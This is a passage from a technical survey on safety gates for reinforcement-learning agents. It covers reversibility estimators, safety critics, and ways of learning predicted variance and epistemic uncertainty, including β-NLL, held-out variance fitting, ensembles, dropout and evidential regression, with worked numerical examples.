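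Φ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Φ(s, a) + αy

The experiments used an α of 0.01, so starting values matter. An entry that starts at 0.1 needs 59 returns in a row to pass 0.5.

*Learning to Undo* makes four criticisms of the precedence estimator. The classifier can learn the habits of the agent that produced its data, its fixed window misses slow returns, the same threshold applies to every state, and the agent has no way to undo a damaging action. The first two also apply to the table, which records returns under the agent's own policy and has its own window, K. For the arm that only pushes to the right, the table would also converge to 0.

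The method reportedly cut falls by 99.8 percent in CliffWalking, a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and illegal pick-ups and drop-offs by 99.9 percent in Taxi, where the agent must pick up and deliver a passenger. The full method has a second component, *rollback*, which returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected, and separate tests of the components show which one mattered.

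| Agent | CliffWalking: mean return | Falls per episode | Taxi: mean return | Illegal actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

The reversibility estimate alone made the agent perform slightly worse than plain Q-learning in both tasks. Rollback alone did slightly better than the full method. The best K in Taxi was 0, which leaves the agent no time to come back.

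Rollback isn't a substitute for a gate, either. The agent decides to roll back after it has seen the reward, which in CliffWalking means after the fall. In Taxi it rolled back about 111 times per episode, roughly as often as the plain agent acted illegally, so it apparently kept attempting illegal actions and undoing them. An agent that can always return to its previous state faces no irreversible actions, and *Learning to Undo* acknowledges that real systems may lack a rollback step. Its experiments are evidence against using this estimate as a penalty in two small grid tasks, but they don't show how well it would work in a gate.

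### Asking whether a reset would succeed

A reset policy is trained to return to earlier states, while an agent pursuing its task returns to them mostly by accident. The reset policy's success rate is therefore usually closer to φ, the highest rate any policy could achieve.

The label for failure is still imperfect. Eysenbach and colleagues treat a state as irreversible if the reset policy fails N times in a row. A truly irreversible state always produces N failures, but a reversible one can too if the reset policy is poor.

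Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *SAC-Loco*, collected reset labels on a large scale for a four-legged robot that must keep its balance under strong pushes. Whenever the walking policy failed in simulation, they stored the 150 time steps before the failure. They then restarted the simulator from each stored state, ran a separate recovery policy, and recorded whether it saved the robot. They trained a network to predict these outcomes using log loss. The same recovery policy takes over when the network's score drops too low, so the network predicts whether the gate's actual fallback will work, as a gate requires. However, a physical robot can't restart from the middle of a fall, and any change to the recovery policy makes the labels outdated.

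When a person has to supply the labels, *When to Ask for Help* shows how to label a whole run by checking only a few states. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the labeler only has to find the first irreversible state. Binary search finds it in about ten checks for a run of 1,000 steps.

### The probability of a violation

None of these targets measures harm. A safety critic does, and its labels require only a signal c(s) that equals 1 if state s is a violation, such as a puck on the floor, and 0 otherwise. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, and Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train the critic with the same Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action through the value of the next one:

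Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

If the puck is already on the floor, the value is 1. Otherwise it is γ times the expected value one step later, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides on recorded steps, so the 1 from a single fall spreads backwards to the pushes that led to it.

If γ is 1 and the episode ends at the first violation, Q is the probability that a violation ever happens, as Thananjeyan and colleagues note. This is the p in the threshold rule. A smaller γ gives later violations less weight, so Q is no longer that probability. At γ = 0.9, a certain loss 36 steps away has a value of 0.0225, which is below a threshold of 2.4 percent, so the gate allows the action. Q will exceed the threshold as the loss gets closer, but by then the arm may be unable to prevent it. *EigenSafe*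 (2025) argues more generally that many safety critics learn surrogate values that don't correspond to the actual probability of staying safe.

An estimator can predict safety over a fixed horizon. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) predicts the probability of staying safe for the next H steps. This prediction can be checked against observed frequencies, but it doesn't account for anything that happens after step H.

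A critic must also be trained on violations. Srinivasan and colleagues first let the agent fail in a practice environment, while Thananjeyan and colleagues start from recorded violations, whose collection people can supervise. As the policy improves, new violations become rare, and further training may erase what the critic learned from earlier ones. The receding-horizon method therefore stores safe and unsafe steps separately, so that training can continue to include both. But if the training batches contain a larger share of unsafe steps than the robot encounters, the critic will overstate the risk until someone corrects the scale of its estimates.

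The labels depend on the policy here too. Suppose a cautious push leaves the puck five centimetres from the edge. If the arm then moves at random, it knocks the puck off 30 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if it moves carefully. A gate with a threshold of 2.4 percent would block the push in the first case and allow it in the second. Srinivasan and colleagues describe this problem in data from early training, where reckless later moves make a cautious action look unsafe. To address it, they train the critic on the behaviour of the policy that the critic restricts. Thananjeyan and colleagues likewise use data from the combined policy, including the moves of its recovery policy. This seems the right choice for a gate, since the relevant risk depends on what will control the arm after the push.

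### Predicting for the best possible policy

Another approach is to remove the policy from the target. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, do this for deterministic worlds, where an action either leaves a way to avoid failure forever or doesn't. They replace the average over the policy's next actions with the best available action, and drop the discount:

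b(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) min over a′ of b(s′, a′)

The value b is 0 for a safe action and 1 for a doomed one. Without a discount, the equation has more than one solution. One of them labels every action doomed, because if all later values are 1, so is their minimum. Castellano and colleagues avoid this solution by supplying states they know to be safe, and they prove that each of the other solutions identifies a region where the agent can stay safe forever. Most designers keep a discount because it guarantees a single solution, although it makes the values somewhat less accurate. *FAITH* (2026) combines a discount with a second network for finding the least harmful next action, and treats the result as a practical estimate rather than a certificate.

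A critic of this kind assumes excellent play after the push. If the fallback is clumsier than that, the gate will underestimate the risk.

*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) learns the shortest distance from any state to any other, including the distance back to a past state. The distance can differ by direction, as it must if breaking a vase is easier than repairing it. The method relies on the triangle inequality, which means that the shortest route from A to C is never longer than a route through B. It can therefore combine steps from different runs into a way back that no single run contains. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that contrastive learning, a common way to learn such distances, recovers only the distance under the policy that collected the data.

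The 2023 method would correct the error about the left-to-right push if a run from any policy included a push to the left. Its guarantee depends on data that cover the states well enough, which the arm that only pushed right does not have.

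## Training a network to predict its own variance

When a gate uses the puck's stopping distance, its network predicts the mean μ and the variance σ² of a normal distribution. At the 2.4 percent threshold, the gate allows a push only if the mean is at least about two standard deviations from the edge. If the mean is 10 centimetres from the edge, the push passes if σ is below about 5 centimetres, so an error in σ can matter as much as an error in μ.

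Each push yields only one distance, so no one can label it with its variance. Nix and Weigend (1994) showed in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* how a network can learn the variance without such labels by maximum likelihood.

### The Gaussian loss

A normal distribution assigns the outcome y the density

exp(−(y − μ)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

Taking minus the logarithm and dropping a constant gives the Gaussian NLL:

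L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term penalises a large variance. The second penalises a miss, and does so more heavily when the variance is small. With e = y − μ for the residual, the gradients are

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − e²) / (2σ⁴)

The second gradient is zero only at σ² = e², so for a fixed residual the loss is lowest when the variance equals the residual squared. For a residual of 2, the loss is 2.0 at a variance of 1, 1.19 at a variance of 4 and 1.51 at a variance of 16.

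Over many pushes from the same position, the best variance is the average squared residual, which has two parts:

E[e²] = Var(Y) + (μ − E[Y])²

The learned variance includes the model's own error as well as chance. If the stopping distance has a standard deviation of 4 centimetres and the predicted mean is off by 3, the average squared residual is 16 + 9 = 25, and the network learns a standard deviation of 5. Nix and Weigend's second test, on measurements from a laser, is an example. The noise there was a known rounding error, and the learned error bars showed where the model fitted badly.

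Two familiar losses follow from the same principle. If the variance is fixed at 1, the Gaussian NLL is half the squared error. For yes/no labels, the NLL is minus the log of the probability given to the observed label, which is the log loss that trains the precedence estimator. A yes/no network outputs only p, usually by passing a raw score through the sigmoid function. The gradient with respect to that score is p − y, so the worst predictions always have the largest gradients. A Gaussian network, however, can also reduce its loss on a bad prediction by raising the variance, which causes most of the method's problems.

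### Why badly predicted points stop counting

The gradient for the mean is the residual divided by the variance. A point with a residual of 2 and a variance of 4 has a gradient of size 0.5, while a point with a residual of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01 has a gradient of size 10. The badly predicted point's gradient is therefore 20 times smaller than the well predicted point's, whereas under squared error it would be 20 times larger.

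Seitzer and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 points from a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The network reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates with squared error, but still fitted the wave badly after 10 million with the Gaussian NLL. In shorter runs with other optimizer settings, the typical error never fell below 0.1, ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

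The network first learned a nearly straight line, and its predicted variance rose to match the residuals. For a flat line through the middle of the wave, the average squared residual is about 0.08. The network then began to fit the left end of the wave, where the variance could fall toward the true value of 0.0001. At that variance, a squared error in the fitted part counts about 800 times as much as one in the unfitted part, so further training mostly improves predictions that are already good. Seitzer and colleagues calculated that the loss had the same effect as sampling each badly fitted point with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, instead of 1 in 1,000.

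This weighting can also help. Nix and Weigend credited it with improving their network's predictions on new data, and *Halo* (2026) reports that forecasting networks make better point predictions when they also learn the spread. A point with a large residual should count for less if the residual is due to chance, because the point then carries little information about the mean, but it should count for more if the network hasn't yet learned to predict it. The loss treats both situations the same way.

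Seitzer and colleagues found the second case in a simulated task where an agent slides an object along a line and a network predicts how far the object will move in the next step. The network trained with the Gaussian NLL made very accurate predictions for most steps, but it also made a long tail of bad ones with high predicted variance. They found that this tail contained the most important steps in the data, the non-trivial physical interactions.

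### What this does to a gate

A puck goes over an edge because something touches it, so the gate depends on the contact steps, which the network tends to model as noise. Suppose a hard push always sends the puck over the edge, but the network predicts that it will stop 10 centimetres short. If the variance has settled at the squared residual, the predicted risk is at least 16 percent, and the gate correctly stops the push. But if the network also predicts 10 centimetres for a harmless push that always ends 3 centimetres from the edge, the residual of 7 centimetres gives a predicted risk of about 8 percent, and the gate stops that push too.

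Such a gate blocks most pushes that the network predicts badly, and a blocked push produces no data that could correct the predicted mean. The designer may also attribute the high variance to chance and conclude that no observation would reduce it, although both pushes have perfectly predictable results.

A more dangerous error occurs when the network doesn't distinguish hard pushes from gentle ones and makes the same prediction for both. Suppose 95 percent of these pushes end 10 centimetres from the edge and 5 percent end 10 centimetres beyond it. The best single mean is 9 centimetres and the best variance is 19 square centimetres, which gives a predicted risk of about 2 percent. The gate allows them all, although the true risk is 5 percent, twice the threshold. The mean and variance are correct, but a normal curve doesn't fit outcomes that form two clusters. A yes/no estimator trained on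 the same pushes would give a risk of 5 percent, and the gate would stop them. This is a good reason to prefer yes/no labels, when they are available, for a question as simple as whether the puck falls.

### Keeping the mean accurate

Seitzer and colleagues' own remedy, *β-NLL*, multiplies each point's loss by a power of its predicted variance:

L_β = stop(σ²ᵝ) × [½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)]

"Stop" means that training treats the factor as a fixed number and computes no gradient through it. The gradient for the mean becomes

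(μ − y) / σ²⁻²ᵝ

With β = 0, this is the ordinary Gaussian NLL. With β = 1, the variance cancels out of the gradient for the mean, so the mean is trained as it would be under squared error. With β = 0.5, the residual in that gradient is divided by the standard deviation instead of the variance, so the two points from the earlier example affect the mean equally. For any β, the best variance for a fixed residual is still the squared residual.

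The table compares these settings on the sliding task and on a harder task in which a simulated robot arm lifts an object. Errors are root-mean-square errors on test data, and a higher log-likelihood is better.

| Loss | Pull of the badly predicted point | Pull of the well predicted point | Sliding: error | Sliding: log-likelihood | Arm: error | Arm: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
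| Gaussian NLL (β = 0) | 0.5 | 10 | 0.0192 | 7.97 | 0.00163 | 18.72 |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.0064 | 9.28 | 0.00096 | 24.68 |
| β = 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0074 | 6.58 | 0.00102 | 21.32 |
| Squared error | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0068 | none | 0.00103 | none |

On the sliding task, β = 0.5 cut the error to a third of that from the ordinary loss. The advantage was smaller on 12 standard regression datasets, where plain squared error was always the most accurate method or statistically tied for most accurate. Losses based on the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution, which also appears in evidential regression, generally gave better likelihoods than β-NLL but less accurate mean predictions.

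A *warm-up* trains only the mean, using squared error, before switching to the Gaussian NLL. The network then starts the second phase with small residuals, so few points begin with an inflated variance. *Bayesian neural network correction of RANS turbulence models with uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses this two-phase schedule for a model of turbulent flow. But the warm-up must be tuned to last long enough, and the second phase brings back the same weighting. In a reinforcement learning agent, a kind of contact that first occurs after the switch gets no warm-up.

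*Separated training* keeps two losses throughout. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAAL*, used it to predict properties of particles in the air:

mean loss = (y − μ)²

variance loss = ½ log σ² + (y − stop(μ))² / (2σ²)

total = mean loss + 0.1 × variance loss

The stop-gradient keeps the variance loss from directly changing the mean output. The loss can still change the layers that both outputs share, but the factor of 0.1 limits how much. An earlier method called Faithful blocks that influence too, so the mean trains exactly as it would without the variance output.

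*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives uncertain points more weight. It multiplies each squared error by 1 + wσ, where w is larger for rarer outcomes. On photographs of people at ages with fewer than 20 training examples, this loss reduced the average error in predicted age to 10.8 years, from 13.4 with plain squared error. The loss is attractive for a gate because falls are rare too. It is also risky, because if the variance on some pushes really is due to chance, the extra weight will train the network to fit noise.

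(Another option changes what the network outputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) has it predict μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), from which one can recover the mean and variance, because training the two directly is often unstable.)

### Fitting the variance afterwards

All these methods learn the variance from the same data as the mean, which is a problem for large networks. A network with enough capacity can fit every training point exactly, including the noise. The residuals then go to zero, and the gradient for the variance becomes 1/(2σ²), which is always positive and grows as σ² shrinks. This drives the variance toward zero faster and faster. A gate using that variance would treat the predicted outcome of every push as certain.

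Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, avoid the collapse by fitting the variance last, on data that the mean has never seen:

1. Train a network for the mean alone, with squared error, and freeze it.
2. Run held-out examples through it and save the activations of each layer.
3. For each layer, fit a small linear model that turns the activations into a variance, using the Gaussian NLL with the mean fixed.
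4. Average the resulting normal distributions, which share one mean but have different variances.

The idea goes back to Nix and Weigend, who fitted the variance on held-out data in one phase of training a shallow network. Using every layer is new. A network trained only on the mean may discard information that affects only the spread. For example, dust on the table could make the stopping distance less predictable without changing its average, so the last layer might contain no information about dust. Earlier layers often still contain such information. In most of the experiments, variance models fitted to a middle layer beat those fitted to the last one, and the average over all layers usually did best.

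Jordahn and colleagues compared their method with the ordinary Gaussian NLL, β-NLL, Faithful and the alternative outputs on 13 prediction targets, ten of which were properties of molecules. Their method had the best test NLL on ten of the 13 targets. The table gives results for one molecular property, internal energy at absolute zero. Lower is better in every column. The middle column shows the collapse, and the last shows the NLL after multiplying all variances by a constant fitted on held-out data.

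| Method | Mean absolute error | Test NLL before rescaling | Test NLL after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL | 5.89 | 28.5 | −2.93 |
| β-NLL | 5.48 | 30.1 | −2.86 |
| Faithful | 5.62 | 27.2 | −2.32 |
| Variance fitted afterwards | 5.64 | not needed | −3.46 |

On a closely related energy, the method beat the others with 200 held-out molecules, compared with 110,000 for training the mean. It lost to β-NLL on California house prices. It also can't correct a poor mean. On one molecular property, the squared-error network had an average error of 0.077, against 0.043 for β-NLL, and the variance fitted on top of it also gave a worse NLL.

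Jordahn and colleagues also did not find the problem that Seitzer and colleagues described. In their experiments, networks trained on the Gaussian NLL predicted the mean about as well as the others if training continued until the mean stopped improving. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped training too soon, when the NLL on validation data was best. This could explain part of the results on the sliding task, where Seitzer and colleagues selected their models by validation likelihood. It can't explain the failure on the sine wave, which the network still hadn't learned after 10 million updates. Network size may matter more. Jordahn and colleagues used large networks, and Seitzer and colleagues got somewhat better fits from larger ones. Estimators for gates are often small, so it seems unwise to assume they will avoid the problem.

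| Remedy | What trains the mean | What trains the variance | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-NLL | Residuals divided by a power of σ | The same data, at the same time | β needs choosing; the variance can still collapse |
| Warm-up | Squared error, then the Gaussian NLL | The same data, after a delay | New situations get no warm-up |
| Separated training | Squared error | The same data, with the mean held fixed | The variance can still collapse |
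| Variance fitted afterwards | Squared error | Held-out data, with the network frozen | Needs refitting whenever the network changes |

If the estimator's training ends before the gate goes into use, fitting the variance after training, on held-out data, seems the best choice because it leaves the mean unchanged and prevents the collapse. But the held-out data must contain enough of the events that matter. If one push in a hundred involves a hard contact, 200 held-out pushes will include about two. If the estimator keeps learning while the gate is in use, β-NLL with β = 0.5 is a sensible starting point and takes one extra line of code.

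### When the targets come from the network itself

So far every residual has compared a prediction with something that happened. A critic mostly lacks such outcomes. It learns from a *bootstrapped* target, which combines one observed reward with an estimate of everything after it:

T = r + γ Q̄(s′, a′)

Here Q̄ is usually a slightly older copy of the critic. Mai, Mani and Paull (2022), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty Estimation*, split the variance of this target with the law of total variance:

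Var(T) = γ² E[Var(Q̄)] + γ² Var(E[Q̄]) + Var(r)

The first term comes from the copy's uncertainty about the value of the next step. The other two come from chance in the environment and in the policy's choice of action. A variance output trained on the residuals of T cannot separate these terms.

Suppose a push always leads to the same next state, whose true value is 50. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the correct value of the push is 45. If the copy changes during training and estimates the next state's value as 40 half the time and 60 the other half, the targets are 36 and 54. The critic then learns a standard deviation of 9, even though the outcome of the push is not random.

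The learned variance can also be far too small. If the copy always estimates 60, the target is always 54, and the critic learns a variance near zero around a value that is 9 too high. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem with a critic trained for a language model. The critic soon explained nearly all the variation in its own bootstrapped targets but did not predict the observed returns accurately. Training became more stable when the critic learned from the final observed reward instead.

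Bootstrapping also hides randomness that lies more than one step ahead. Suppose a gentle push always leaves the puck where the next push has an even chance of losing it. A safety critic with γ = 1 gives that spot a value of 0.5, so the target for the gentle push is always 0.5, with zero variance, even though the outcome is as uncertain as a yes/no outcome can be. *Revisiting Gaussian mixture critics in off-policy reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a critic that avoids this by predicting a distribution of returns, as a mixture of normal curves, and building its targets from samples of the next step's distribution instead of its mean. Later randomness then carries back to earlier actions, and the mixture can represent two clusters, such as pucks that stay and pucks that fall. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) also avoids a single normal curve for its critic, because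 returns can cluster around several values. Both critics still learn from their own estimates, so errors in those estimates remain in the predicted spread.

Training on complete observed returns removes the bootstrapping error but not the model's own error. *EasyPPO* (2026) derives for critics the same split that applies to the puck's stopping distance, in which the expected squared residual is the squared error of the prediction plus the variance of the return. A variance output adds even less to a safety critic with γ = 1, because the predicted risk already determines the variance of a yes/no outcome. Any further information in that output must come from unstable targets or the critic's misfit.

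Mai and colleagues gave each of five critics its own variance output and used the predicted variances to give unreliable targets less weight. Their agent solved a simulated moon-landing task in a median of 227 episodes, compared with 305 for a similar agent with ordinary ensembles, and a noisy pole-balancing task in 112 instead of 174. It did no better than the similar agent on a task where the difficulty is finding any reward. A single critic with a variance output did worse than five, probably because its variance estimates were unstable.

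These results don't show that the variances are accurate enough for a gate. The method sets the weights for unreliable targets by comparing variances within a batch, so it can work even if their scale is wrong, but a gate with a fixed threshold on σ needs the correct scale. Giving high-variance steps less weight could also slow a safety critic's learning from the steps just before an accident.

*CACTO-BIC* (Alboni, Crestaz et al., 2026) trains a separate network to predict the critic's standard deviation, after each round of critic updates, to avoid trouble early in learning. It uses the predictions to find states where the true value jumps, because a critic with smooth outputs makes large errors there. Starting from states with a high predicted standard deviation let the agent match the original method with 30 to 40 percent as many solved trajectories. The value also jumps at the table edge,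 where a millimetre can decide whether the puck stays on. A high prediction near the edge is a reasonable warning for a gate, even if it mostly reflects the critic's own error rather than chance.

### Settings that prevent numerical trouble

A variance must be positive, so networks usually output its logarithm, s = log σ², and the loss becomes ½s + ½e² exp(−s), where e is the residual. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with the mean held fixed, a variance trained this way converges exponentially fast to the squared residual. The gradient with respect to s is ½(1 − e²/σ²), which stays below ½ when the variance is too large but can become huge and negative when it is too small. With a residual of 2, the gradient is 0.375 at a variance of 16 and about −20,000 at a variance of 0.0001. A single surprising example can therefore produce an update large enough to disrupt the whole network.

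Setting a minimum variance limits this. Seitzer and colleagues pass the raw output through the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive, then add 10⁻⁸ and cap the result at 1,000. Jiang and colleagues add 10⁻⁶. The turbulence model instead uses a prior that discourages very small and very large standard deviations.

The right variance floor depends on the units of the target. Seitzer and colleagues rescaled their targets to have a variance of 1, so a floor of 10⁻⁸ allows a standard deviation of one ten-thousandth of the typical spread. If stopping distances typically vary by 10 centimetres, that is a hundredth of a millimetre. If a camera locates the puck only to within 2 millimetres, a floor of 0.04 square centimetres would better match the measurement error.

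The average error is a poor guide to whether training has worked, because a few hundred badly predicted contacts barely change it. Seitzer and colleagues plotted the residuals on a logarithmic scale, where the steps that training had ignored on the sliding task appeared as a separate group with much larger errors. A designer who sees such a group should check which pushes are in it before trusting the variance predicted for them. A designer using β-NLL must also track the ordinary NLL during training, since the weighted loss can rise or fall without the predictions getting worse or better.

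## Estimating what the model has not seen

The Gaussian NLL sums terms only for the recorded pushes, so the variance output on an unfamiliar input is whatever the weights happen to produce. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 centimetres for pushes made 40 centimetres from the edge and 2 centimetres for pushes made 30 centimetres from it. A network trained only on these pushes might learn that the spread halves every 10 centimetres. It would then predict a standard deviation of a quarter of a centimetre at the edge, and the loss would not penalise this prediction because no pushes were recorded there.

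*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) shows the same kind of error in a collision predictor. The training data contained obstacles only on the agent's right. When an obstacle appeared on the left, the predictor labelled some collision courses as safe. Only the spread among several versions of the prediction indicated that these labels might be wrong. Most estimates of epistemic uncertainty likewise measure how differently a model could have turned out, given the same data.

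### Ensembles

The most direct way to find out is to train several models. The designer trains K networks from different random starting weights, often giving each its own sample of the data, drawn with replacement (*bootstrapping*). For every proposed push the gate runs all K networks. If network k predicts a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, the law of total variance gives

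Var(Y) = (1/K) Σ σₖ² + (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. Take three members with means 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and variances 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03:

aleatoric: (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.02

epistemic: (0.2² + 0² + 0.2²) / 3 ≈ 0.027

The total is about 0.047, but three members give only a rough estimate. Dividing by K − 1 instead of K, the usual way to estimate a population's variance from a sample, would raise the epistemic part to 0.04.

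If 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 were instead three predicted probabilities of losing the puck, the epistemic part would still be 0.027, and the aleatoric part would be the average of p(1 − p), which is about 0.183.

K networks need K times the training and K times the computation at each decision, although the networks can run in parallel.

#### When all members are wrong together

Suppose three ensemble members put the risk of a push at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 percent, while the true risk is 6 percent. Their standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points. Even a cautious gate that adds three standard deviations to the average gets only 1.5 percent, well below the 2.4 percent threshold, and allows the push. Twenty more members would not help if they had learned from the same data, perhaps recorded before someone waxed the table. Using the highest estimate also fails, because every estimate is too low.

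Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-VI* that disagreement among critics measures how their errors differ and can't represent an error they share. They therefore never let the uncertainty fall below a floor, which they fix in advance and check on held-out data. In the puck example, a floor of half a percentage point on the standard deviation would raise the gate's figure to 2.5 percent, just enough to stop the push. But such a floor covers only errors of the size found in the held-out data, so it offers no protection on a table unlike any in that sample.

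Ensemble members can also agree because they all fill gaps in the data the same way. In a regression test in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026), the uncertainty of a ten-member ensemble collapsed between clusters of training points, where it should have been high. One known remedy is to add to each member its own fixed random function gₖ, so that the member predicts fₖ + gₖ. Training makes fₖ cancel gₖ on the data, but elsewhere the two should not cancel, so the members should disagree.

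The remedy works only if gₖ varies enough. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the usual choice, a small random network, was close to a straight line over the whole range, so cancelling it at the data points also cancelled it in the gaps. They instead built gₖ from random cosine waves with an adjustable length scale. A length scale of 2 centimetres would leave high uncertainty for a push 10 centimetres from any recorded one. This assumes that distance between inputs measures their similarity, which is reasonable for positions and speeds but doubtful for raw camera images.

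### Dropout sampling

*Dropout* switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Designers normally disable it after training, but *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps it on. The gate passes the same input through one network K times, with different units switched off each time, and treats the K outputs as if they came from an ensemble. This avoids training extra networks but still takes K passes per decision.

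Lütjens and colleagues describe the method as an approximation to Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, meaning roughly an average over many functions weighted by how well each fits the data. The approximation can be poor, as a small example shows. Suppose two units contribute 6 and 4 centimetres to a predicted stopping distance of 10. If dropout keeps each unit with probability q, and divides its contribution by q to preserve the average, the variance of the output is

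(6² + 4²) × (1 − q) / q

The standard deviation is 4.7 centimetres with q = 0.7 and 2.4 with q = 0.9, so its scale comes largely from q, which the designer picked. The formula does not include the number of recorded pushes, so another thousand pushes would not change the supposed epistemic uncertainty if they left the weights unchanged.

Lütjens and colleagues acknowledge that dropout can also be overconfident on novel inputs. They combined it with bootstrapping, sampling five networks twenty times each, and the combination detected unfamiliar obstacles. The hundred predictions took 32 milliseconds on a cloud machine with two virtual processors.

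Ensembles don't always do better than dropout. Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods on a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. Dropout reacted more strongly to disturbances, and its two kinds of uncertainty matched the kind of disturbance better. However, they measured the spread in the robot's chosen speed and heading, not in predicted risk. A robot may have two equally safe ways around a pedestrian and be uncertain only about which to take. Similarly, Lütjens and colleagues chose to predict collisions because uncertainty about the best action mixes several objectives.

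Flögel and colleagues also did not use dropout in their critic, because it can make the critic's training targets unstable. The same problem could affect a gate built on a bootstrapped safety critic. The collision predictor avoids it by learning from recorded collisions instead of its own estimates.

### Evidential regression

An estimator that needs only one network and one pass would suit a fast robot. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, proposed one. The network predicts a distribution over the mean and variance of the outcome, using four outputs m, ν, α and β:

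σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

μ ~ Normal(m, σ²/ν)

y ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The first two lines together form a *Normal-Inverse-Gamma* distribution. One can read ν as the number of imaginary observations behind the mean, and 2α as the number behind the variance. The prediction is m, and the uncertainties are

aleatoric: E[σ²] = β / (α − 1)

epistemic: Var(μ) = β / (ν(α − 1))

With ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8, for example, the aleatoric variance is 4 and the epistemic variance is 1.

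The recorded outcome y tests only the average over all possible μ and σ². That average is a Student-t distribution with centre m, 2α degrees of freedom and squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να). Writing Ω for 2β(1 + ν) and Γ for the gamma function, and dropping a constant, its NLL is

L = −½ log ν − α log Ω + (α + ½) log(ν(y − m)² + Ω) + log Γ(α) − log Γ(α + ½)

Amini and colleagues add a regulariser that penalises evidence wherever the prediction misses:

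total loss = L + λ |y − m| (2ν + α)

The method had the best test NLL, or statistically tied for the best, on nine standard regression datasets. It took about 1 millisecond, compared with 3 to 4 for dropout or an ensemble with five samples. Because of that speed, *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses the same formulas in a safety critic for a robot that learns on real hardware.

#### What the data can't identify

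The network has four outputs, but the Student-t distribution has only three parameters. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) showed in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* that this leaves the split between the two uncertainties undetermined. The likelihood depends on ν and β only through β(1 + 1/ν), so with m fixed and α = 3, all three rows below give the same probability to every possible stopping distance.

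| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A gate that stops pushes with an epistemic variance above 2 would allow the push in the top row and stop the other two, but no amount of data could show which row is right. The regulariser can't show this either, because its penalty falls as ν falls, which favours rows further down the table regardless of the data. If training minimised this penalty fully, ν would approach zero and the whole variance of 5 would count as epistemic.

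In practice the method still tends to give high epistemic uncertainty where data are missing. Meinert and colleagues investigated why by training 50 networks on 1,000 points from a noisy cubic curve. The regulariser pushes ν down faster where residuals are large, mostly early in training, so ν reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the curve, and regions that are slow to fit get little evidence. This is a useful heuristic, but it makes the epistemic estimate depend on how training went. The networks also underestimated the aleatoric uncertainty, which peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.7 when the true noise had a standard deviation of 3.

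They suggest using the width of the Student-t distribution for the aleatoric part, because it came out close to 3, and 1/√ν as a relative measure of the epistemic part. The epistemic measure can rank inputs, but it has no units, so a designer can't compare it with a distance to the edge.

*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) found that the network stops learning from examples in regions of high predicted uncertainty, because the gradients there shrink to zero. This further problem is similar to the one with the Gaussian NLL. The paper adds another regulariser to restore the gradients.

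#### The problem beyond four outputs

Removing the spare parameter would not be enough. An outcome tests a predicted probability, but it doesn't directly test how sure the model should have been of it. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that the losses then in use do not reward faithful epistemic uncertainty. Their more general result in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) is that there seems to be no loss that rewards faithful epistemic uncertainty the way the NLL rewards faithful ordinary probabilities.

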